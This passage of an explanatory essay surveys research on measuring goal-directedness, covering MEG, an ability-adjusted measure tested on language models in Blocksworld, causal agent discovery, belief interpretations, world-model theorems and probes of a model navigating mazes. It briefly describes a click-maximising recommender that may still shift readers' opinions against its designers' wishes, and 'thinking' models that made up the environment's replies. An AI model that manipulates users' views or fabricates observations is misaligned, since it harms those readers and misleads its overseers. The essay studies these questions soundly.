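Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change MEG, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG as one that always gets it. The set of policies includes one for each level of expected utility, and β is negative for levels worse than chance. Giving both mice the same score makes sense if MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident. For anyone who finds it strange to call the mouse that runs away goal-directed towards the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving MEG a minus sign whenever the system does worse than chance.

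MEG doesn't exclude the ball in the bowl. Suppose we treat the ball's resting place as a decision between 1,024 places, with lower places having higher utility. The ball always ends up in the single best place, so its MEG is the maximum, log 1,024, or 10 bits in base 2. This is the same as its score for optimisation power. A physicist could predict the resting place equally well without a utility function, but this doesn't affect the ball's MEG, which compares the goal only with chance. The comparison with devices handles this case better.

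### Looking for an unknown goal

Often we don't know what a system's goal is, so we can calculate MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest result. If we suspect the mouse cares about the cheese, we only need to check three cases: it prefers getting the cheese, it prefers missing it, or it is indifferent. The scale of the utility function doesn't matter. For a system that follows instructions, the utility function must also depend on the instruction. Otherwise, a robot that brings tea or coffee on request would seem to have no consistent preference.

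MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system's MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its MEG for the later one. In the longer mouse example, whether the mouse eats depends on its steps only through the final positions of the mouse and the cheese. So if we can detect that the mouse is after a meal, we can also detect a goal concerning those positions. This lets us find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the later outcome, but it also means we can't use MEG to tell whether the system wants the earlier outcome for its own sake.

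The researchers tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, the wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent receives a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. One version of the measure calculates MEG for this reward, and the other uses a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that gives the highest MEG.

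The first experiment made a good policy worse by adding random actions. With 10% random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 70% they were close to zero. As the behaviour became more random, no goal predicted it well.

In the second experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured an optimal policy for each:

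| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores for the true reward were much lower when the goal was larger, though they didn't fall steadily. If many policies do well at a task, success is weaker evidence that a system is trying to succeed. The scores in the last column stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest part of the goal. A utility function that rewards only that part predicts their behaviour better than the true reward does. MEG can therefore attribute a narrower goal to a system than the one it was built to pursue.

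MEG also has two practical difficulties. First, the search for a utility function can get stuck before it reaches the best answer, so its result is only a lower bound. With a single goal square, the search found a utility function that scored 34.3, but the true reward scored 37.8. Second, a system with an occasional fault could look much less goal-directed than it is. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward, while a policy with 10% random actions scored only 2.4. One likely reason is that MEG compares behaviour with a model in which costly mistakes are rare, whereas these random actions were as common beside the cliff as anywhere else.

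### Where MEG can mislead

The most important limit is that someone has to choose the variables that utility can depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because a trivial utility function can reward the system for doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as the state of the grid. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. If we instead leave out the variables a system's goal is about, a low score may just mean that we haven't thought of the right goal. For example, the mouse that always goes left scores 0 for goals about the cheese but 0.69 for goals about its own position.

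MEG also requires access to the environment, because we need to know what other policies would have achieved, and we can't learn that just by watching the system. We can simulate those policies for a mouse in a box, but this is much harder for an animal in a forest or a company in a market. Even in a simulation, the calculation may take too long if there are many variables. CliffWorld is a small environment, with only 40 squares.

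MEG depends on how a system behaves in the situations it actually meets. Two robots with the same policy except for their first step could have very different scores if that step takes one into a room where it moves purposefully and the other into a room where it wanders about. A system might also seem to pursue one thing just because that thing usually goes together with another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment or studying the system's internal workings might help to distinguish these cases.

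### Is the system doing its best?

The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time may know exactly where the cheese is and sometimes not bother to get it, or it may always go where it smells cheese and be wrong 20% of the time. If we describe its policy only in terms of where the cheese is, MEG is 0.19 in both cases. In the second case, describing the policy in terms of what the mouse smells would raise MEG to the full 0.69, but we would first have to know that the mouse goes by smell.

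Everitt, who also worked on MEG, has since proposed a measure that takes ability into account. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

GD = (actual result − baseline result) / (best result its capabilities allow − baseline result).

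All three results are averages, and the baseline is a policy that chooses actions at random. A system that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1. A negative score means the system did worse than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated what it could do.

The mouse's baseline is 0 and its actual result is 0.6. If it knows where the cheese is, the best result within its capabilities is 1, so it scores 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, the best result is 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. A weak chess player who tries her hardest also scores 1, which fits the intuition that skill should matter only to a limited extent.

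The difficulty is finding out what a system is capable of. Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts, test a language model on each part separately, and calculate how well it would do the whole task if it did each part as well as it did in isolation. They used Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model can pick up, stack and measure by typing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. Every measurement has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height, and the model can take any number of measurements. It has the information that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

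There were four main tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, without knowing their heights in advance.
- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to say how to divide all the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height.
- In Plan and Execute, it has to build those two towers as well. There is a 20% chance that each action is replaced by a random one, and a 20% chance that the reply includes an irrelevant extract from Wikipedia.
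- The Combined Task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

For Information Gathering, the separate test is to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded each model's error, then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size for every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the average stack height that the model's measuring ability allows.

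Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. A model could average 17 cm given how accurately it measures, but its towers average 16.5 cm, so it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. Another model measures less accurately and could average only 16 cm. Its towers do average 16 cm, so it scores 1, even though they are shorter than the first model's.

### Language models that measure only once

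Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks. None was clearly fully goal-directed in Information Gathering or the Combined Task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two models had used their full capabilities.

The main problem was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, so its towers were worse than they could have been.

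The goal-directedness scores measured how well a model did relative to its abilities, rather than its success alone. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but had lower scores because they did no better than the others when they also had to choose which towers to build.

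The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures a fairly stable property. Two other tests gave similar results. In one, a tower of 15 blocks fell when it reached a certain height, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to rebuild it. The results matched the other scores except for the Gemini models. In the second, they counted how many measurements a model took when estimating a single block, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked clearly differently.

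Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in Information Gathering improved its results slightly, but they remained well below what it could have achieved given its measuring ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse, especially with five blocks.

The length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the shortfall. To check whether the models were simply getting worse as a conversation got longer, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the original. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

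A model might also fail because it lacks the planning ability to see how the parts fit together. The transcripts provide some evidence against this, since the models nearly always had the right general approach. However, in the three tasks with two towers, the researchers had to hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. The method also relies on models making a full effort on the separate parts. If a model is careless there too, the researchers will underestimate its capabilities, and its score will be too high.

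These results all come from one simulated environment and from models that their developers have since replaced. Everitt and colleagues also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but left them out because these models often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore better evidence that the method works than of how goal-directed newer systems are.

The formula also measures only the goal in the instructions. Developers often train language models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly, and measuring a block ten times conflicts with that training. A model that measures each block once may be making little effort to build a high tower, or it may be pursuing brevity very effectively. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

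## Can a goal be found in a system's causes or internal states?

A system's behaviour can leave its goal uncertain, as with the language models that measured each block only once. Some researchers therefore ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects, and others examine its internal states.

### What if the actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

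They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse can't see it before moving. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Changing the ice or the cheese changes which move is better:

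| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0.7 | Right |
| 75% | 90% | 0.3 | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 0.3 | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 0.7 | Right |

This model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's move, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each one a "mechanism variable", which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the move is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the final position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the chance that the cheese is on the right. Over many runs, the mouse can learn to allow for a changed mechanism, such as ice that is more slippery in every run, but it can't prepare for a change to an ordinary variable, such as a push to the left in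 one run.

The method for discovering agents consists of experiments on these variables:

1. Change one variable, hold all the others but one fixed, and see whether the remaining one responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to the chance of slipping and to the chance that the cheese is on the right.
2. Find out which of these the mouse responds to for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice. Its position was only a means to the cheese.
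3. Make the mouse's move irrelevant to where it ends up. If its decision rule now stops responding to where the cheese is, it was responding because of what its moves could achieve.
4. Label the move as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal. Decisions linked to the same goal belong to the same agent.

MEG can't distinguish a means from an end, but the second step can.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method gives the right answer under five assumptions, some of which are demanding. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relation between a variable and its causes. A person and a robot that share one goal violate another assumption, and the method wrongly identifies them as a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position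 as the goal.

The ball in the bowl is harder to exclude than the rock. Suppose a bell rings when the ball reaches the bottom. Moving the bell to the rim doesn't change where the ball comes to rest, so the ball isn't trying to ring it. But if the outcome is the ball's height, reshaping the bowl changes both how height depends on position and where the ball comes to rest. The experiments would then seem to count its resting place as a decision. Kenton and colleagues' proof excludes such cases by assuming that only decisions respond this way, but whether that is true is part of what we wanted to find out.

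### Thermostats and their designers

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler that runs whenever the thermostat closes its switch. The thermostat still closes the switch when the room is cold, so the room gets even colder. Because the thermostat hasn't adapted, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have made a thermostat that closes its switch when the room is hot. The thermostat and its design process do adapt as a combined system, so that system is an agent.

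The same is true of most AI systems that learn from rewards. Their policy is usually fixed after training, but training them in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. An inherited reflex is presumably similar, with natural selection in place of the designers.

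On this view, a system's goal can depend on its history. If an accident assembled a thermostat from spare parts, it would control the temperature as well as a designed one, but no process would have built it differently to work with a cooler instead of a heater.

Kenton and colleagues' test can also show whether a system influences something on purpose or only by accident. Suppose a website recommends articles to get as many clicks as possible, and its designers don't want it to change its readers' opinions. To try to remove any incentive to do so, they score it on the clicks predicted from a model of each reader's original opinions. But if they fitted the model to data from past readers, it would reflect how recommendations change people. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By this test, the system may still be influencing opinions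 in a goal-directed way.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume we already know how a system works inside. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the system can't see the full state of the world.) They consider a machine with an internal state that changes with each input and determines the machine's output. We can interpret the machine as having a goal if we can consistently read its internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs.

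An interpretation includes a list of hidden states the world might be in, and a rule that translates each of the machine's internal states into probabilities for those hidden states. It also includes a model of how the machine's actions affect the hidden state and how the hidden state produces inputs, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. For the interpretation to be consistent, the machine's new internal state after each input must translate into the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give, and each output must be the action with the highest expected total reward, given the current beliefs.

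One of Biehl and Virgo's examples is a machine whose internal state is a number *m* between 0 and 1. They interpret *m* as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. If *m* is 0, the machine is certain that the hidden state is 2. It then takes action 1, after which the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. According to the model, the next input is "1" with probability 0.2 if the hidden state is 1, and with probability 0.6 if it is 2. If the input is "1", Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of

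(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The machine's own update rule also changes *m* from 0 to 0.25, so the interpretation passes the first check in this case. It passes the second because the machine takes action 1 when *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, which is the known optimal policy for this problem.

The beliefs must be consistent but can be false. A machine can reason perfectly from a false model of the world and never achieve its goal. We can therefore interpret the cat at the empty mousehole as waiting for a mouse that it believes is probably inside. We can also interpret the thermostat without referring to a designer, since an interpretation depends only on how the machine works.

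However, the consistency requirement doesn't exclude any machine whose current state and input fully determine its next state. We can treat the hidden world as an exact copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and interpret each internal state as certainty that the copy is in that state. The beliefs then always update correctly. If the reward is 1 for the output the machine produces in each state and 0 for any other, every output it produces is optimal, so the interpretation is consistent. This is the trivial utility function again, with beliefs added. To exclude it, we would need to restrict the hidden worlds and rewards that an interpretation can use.

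The definition may be too strict, ruling out interpretations we would want to keep. It requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal actions, and no real cat manages either. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these conditions for precision rather than realism. In the same line of research, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops the internal states and interprets only the behaviour an observer can see from outside.

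### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

The trivial interpretation attributes to the system a model of a world that doesn't exist. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its real environment.

Here, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent can always see the current state. Its policy takes the history and a goal as inputs and returns a single action.

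The goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then reach the garden", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If an action leads to some state with probability *P*, an observer can then work out an estimate of *P* from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

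√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. In a simplified case, the mouse on the ice has to make 100 attempts to step right, and it can aim to succeed either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. A capable mouse will choose "more than" if *k* is 60 and "at most" if *k* is 90. If it switches at around 75, the chance of not slipping must be about 75%.

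If *P* is 0.75 and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of depth 101. For an agent with half the best possible chance of success, the same bound holds at depth 201. Even an unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The exception is an agent whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy, even if optimal, need not contain any information about the probabilities.

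They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on different amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the models recovered from the agents' policies still had a low average error. The error fell as the goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the full state, and to agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals.

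The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that its "model" can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem doesn't have this weakness, because an observer can use the recovered model to predict what the environment will do.

But the theorem concerns knowledge of the world, not goals. The agent receives each goal from outside, and the observer has to know what it is. The theorem doesn't establish what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, because a thermostat pursues one goal and can't be given others. The theorem therefore supports only part of the idea that goal-directed systems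 represent something. It shows that a flexible agent has to represent its environment, but doesn't require it to represent its goal.

### Looking for goals in a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe or classifier, to predict something from the activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about what it predicts.

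Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) looks for signs of goal-directedness without knowing the goal. It compares different ways of producing a policy. One is to choose a policy at random, and another is to choose a random reward function and find a near-optimal policy for it. A third uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, so doing well requires looking many steps ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of getting it by a more goal-directed method divided by the probability of getting it by a less goal-directed one. If the two methods are equally common and a classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from the more goal-directed one, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

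Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 small environments with 10 states and 4 actions. They solved half of them to get optimal policies and used random policies in the rest. The most useful clue for distinguishing the two kinds of policy was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. The second most useful was how many other states it could reach.

They then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on school maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from only one random token. This was meant to resemble the difference between dense and sparse rewards. A classifier trained on these copies' activations could also tell the two kinds apart among copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It placed copies that had learned from ten tokens per text between the two kinds,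 although it had not been trained on any such copies.

The classifier had found something that carried over to new data, but it isn't clear that this was goal-directedness. All the copies learned to predict text about maths, but they differed in how much of each text they learned from. Calling the one-token copies more goal-directed depends on the analogy with sparse rewards. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that there is no agreed way to check which systems are goal-directed.

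### A language model's map of a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a known goal and studied both its behaviour and its activations. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid, one step at a time, using a text version of the whole map. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers made 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each.

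The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model may have learned during training that keys usually mean progress in games.

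The researchers then trained a probe on the activations to predict what was in each square. Its accuracy was about 70%, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was 39% accurate on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 76% for the first probe. The activations therefore seem to contain a rough map, though not in a form that is easy to read.

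The researchers used these decoded maps to check whether bad moves were sensible ones based on wrong information. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This is suggestive, but some matches would happen by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. The fit with the decoded maps improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

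Like many recent models, GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it acts. Arghal and colleagues compared the activations before and after this reasoning:

| What the probe decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Before reasoning, the probe also predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. After reasoning, it was worse at predicting five moves but better at predicting up to four. One explanation is that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the maze with a decision about what to do next.

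A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid with the goal or the model in a different place. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing one layer at the points where the probes had found the map didn't affect its moves. Even if the model uses the map, representing the goal square's location isn't the same as having the goal of reaching it. The model probably represented the useless key's location too, and in most runs it left the key alone.

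### Is a goal a matter of behaviour or of structure?

Researchers who look inside a system can disagree about what they are looking for. On one view, goal-directedness depends only on behaviour, and internal structure is just evidence of how the system would behave. The argument is that we attribute goals in order to predict what systems will do, so two systems that would act identically in every possible situation must be equally goal-directed. Behaviour here includes what a system would do in situations that never arise. Nobody can observe that, so studying the system's internal structure may be the best way to predict it.

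The other view is that a system's internal structure is part of what we mean by a goal. If two finite systems with general intelligence behaved the same way in every situation, they would almost certainly think in much the same way too. An infinite table of responses could imitate either of them, but nobody will ever encounter one, so it is a poor guide to what our concepts should cover. Knowing how a system works also helps in real cases. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, but its network can play well without any search. The versions with and without search might be hard to tell apart from a few games, yet knowing which one is playing would help us predict its moves in unusual positions.

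Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that we can't distinguish a real agent from a good imitation by behaviour alone, so they propose a structural requirement for agency. They divide systems into three classes. The first responds to its current input and has no memory. The second has a memory but always processes information by the same rules. In the third, the system's own activity changes those rules. Only systems in the third class can have agency, though being in it isn't enough. Thermostats belong to the first or second class, depending on the type, so they aren't agents.

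This requirement fits the common intuition that thermostats are too simple to be agents. But it also seems to exclude a chess program whose rules stay fixed after training, however well it adapts its play to its opponent's moves. Kagan and colleagues are defining agency, so they could reply that the program has a goal but isn't an agent. In that case, we couldn't use their classes to determine which systems have goals.

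The AlphaGo example doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who defines goals by behaviour can agree that structure helps with prediction. The two views differ only on systems that would behave identically in every situation but work differently inside. For real systems, the practical question is how much we can learn without looking inside. Behavioural experiments were enough to show that the Portia spider doesn't plan its route. But behaviour alone couldn't show whether the language model's wrong turns in the maze came from a poor map or weak pursuit of the goal. The decoded maps could help separate these explanations, but only if further experiments show that the model uses them.

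## Is goal-directedness a fact about the system or about the observer?

Anyone who measures goal-directedness first has to decide which goals to consider and where the system ends. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure it objectively. They argue that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. They support this with puzzles about behaviour and an experiment on the weights of neural networks.

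### Mazes in which every choice is equally good

In a maze with no cheese, every route is as good as any other, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as it can. Rajcic and Søgaard think this makes definitions like MEG too permissive, since any agent would count as directed towards anything it can't influence.

But MEG is 0 for anything a system can't influence, so this mouse scores 0 for getting cheese, whatever it does.

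Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. That is true only in the sense that they all get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of evidence for goal-directedness, and a score of 0 means these runs provide none. The mouse may still want cheese, just as the salmon still had a goal when its stream had dried up. To find out, we could put cheese in the maze on half the runs. A mouse that gets it whenever it can would then score 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.35, because the empty runs add nothing.

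In the second puzzle, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is again as good as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the guarantee about things a system can't influence covers this case, because the mouse's moves do lead to different states along the way. But even without that guarantee, MEG is 0 if utility depends only on ending up in the hole, because every policy then has the same expected utility.

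The answer changes if utility also depends on how long the journey takes. If the left route is shorter and the choice of route counts as a single decision, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for reaching the hole quickly. This doesn't contradict the score of 0, because reaching the hole and reaching it quickly are different goals.

The measure by Everitt and colleagues is undefined in both mazes. The actual result, the baseline and the best possible result are all equal, so the formula divides 0 by 0. This counts against Rajcic and Søgaard's suggestion that the measure might work better because it allows for what a system is able to do.

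### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Now suppose there is cheese and the mouse gets it every time. It might want this particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard call the general problem one of granularity. A goal is a list of conditions, and someone can always add another. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted to win, or to win within a certain time.

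A score of 0 doesn't help here, because there is plenty of evidence and it supports all the candidates equally. If one piece of cheese is the only food in the maze, the mouse gets that piece, gets some cheese and satisfies its hunger in exactly the same runs. Each run therefore has the same value under all three utility functions. Each policy also has the same expected utility under all three, so the mouse's MEG is 0.69 for each.

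A different maze can separate some of these goals. Suppose it has cheese on one side and nuts on the other, and the mouse always goes to the cheese. The mouse scores 0.69 for wanting cheese but 0 for wanting to end its hunger, since either food would end it. We would need another maze to find out whether it wanted cheddar or any cheese. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals, and we could always add more conditions.

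Arghal and colleagues cite a result that an observer who can design environments can identify an agent's goal, if the agent sees everything, maximises utility perfectly and carries its goal over perfectly to new environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Even with an ideal agent, the observer has to specify which features of the environment the goal might concern.

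The results can also be ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If it runs towards a block of yellow wax, it may have wanted anything yellow, or it may have wanted cheese and made a mistake. They use the example to argue that an agent's goal depends partly on its surroundings. If so, watching the mouse more closely might not reveal its goal, but knowing how it came to search for yellow things might.

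### Reading a task from a network's weights

To test whether a system's goals can be detected from its internals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks required separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed. They chose clouds that a linear network could always separate, so training was certain to succeed. They then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance.

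They explain this by "multiple realizability", meaning that systems can pursue the same goal through very different inner workings. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then the result by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. A classifier that considers each weight separately may find nothing in common between these networks.

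The weights determine everything a network does, so they can contain the information even when a classifier fails to find it. If a network trained on one task does badly at the other, anyone with its weights can run it on both and see which one it learned. If it does equally well at both, the classifiers may have no difference in behaviour to find.

Other experiments have recovered this kind of information from weights. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used small networks trained to imitate simple machines. With 1,000 examples for each of five machines, four standard classifiers identified the machine 87% to 100% of the time. With 100 more complicated machines, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. But for one of the simple machines, no classifier could reliably distinguish normal networks from those with a hidden extra behaviour.

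The choice of classifier and data also matters. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 networks to recognise images. Given separate statistics for each layer, a simple classifier could often identify which set of images a network was trained on, but it did worse with statistics for the whole network.

Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment therefore shows that some classifiers can't identify the tasks some networks were trained on, which is much weaker than showing that the networks contain no information about those tasks. Identifying a network's training task is also different from identifying a goal, since a network that only sorts points takes no actions in an environment. Multiple realizability is still a good reason to doubt that all systems with the same goal share an internal signature, but systems without a shared signature could still have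 the same goal.

### Four choices behind every agent

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader argument. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and claim that we can only measure it relative to a "reference frame". A frame is a set of choices that lets us decide whether a system has each of four properties:

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could count a learning program's random-number generator as part of the program or leave it outside. The best policy can depend on where we draw the line.
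- **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall. The causal experiments of Kenton and colleagues can test for this property, but one plausible set of variables may reveal an agent where another doesn't.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees is perfect at setting it to 20 degrees. To dismiss this as a meaningless goal, we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness in prediction.
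- **Adaptation.** A working thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold, so it adapts if any change in output counts. It also responds to each temperature in the same way every time, so we could equally say that its behaviour never changes.

These examples give good reason to think that an observer has to choose a frame. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is harder to establish. An observer could draw a boundary around half the mouse and a patch of floor, but the mouse's behaviour would then be much harder to predict. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive power, and if that works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

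Their claims about the four properties also allow exceptions. They say that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, for example, and that in some cases two choices of variables give opposite answers. So a chess player might still count as an agent in every reasonable frame.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical so far, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof. In physics, a train's speed depends on the frame in which we measure it, but an exact rule converts its speed in one frame into its speed in another. Abel and colleagues don't offer a similar rule for agency.

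### Patterns that only some descriptions reveal

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that something can be real even if we can see it only from a certain point of view. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 20 dots are the wrong colour, we can still describe the picture with a short rule and 200 bits of exceptions, because ten bits are enough to identify any one dot. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

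He applies the idea to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At the next step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, stay as it is if exactly two are, and be off otherwise. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who applied the rule to every cell could predict everything perfectly, but it would take an enormous amount of work. An observer who recognised the chess program could often predict what the cells would do next by working out the best move. The second observer would sometimes be wrong, but the pattern existed before anyone noticed it.

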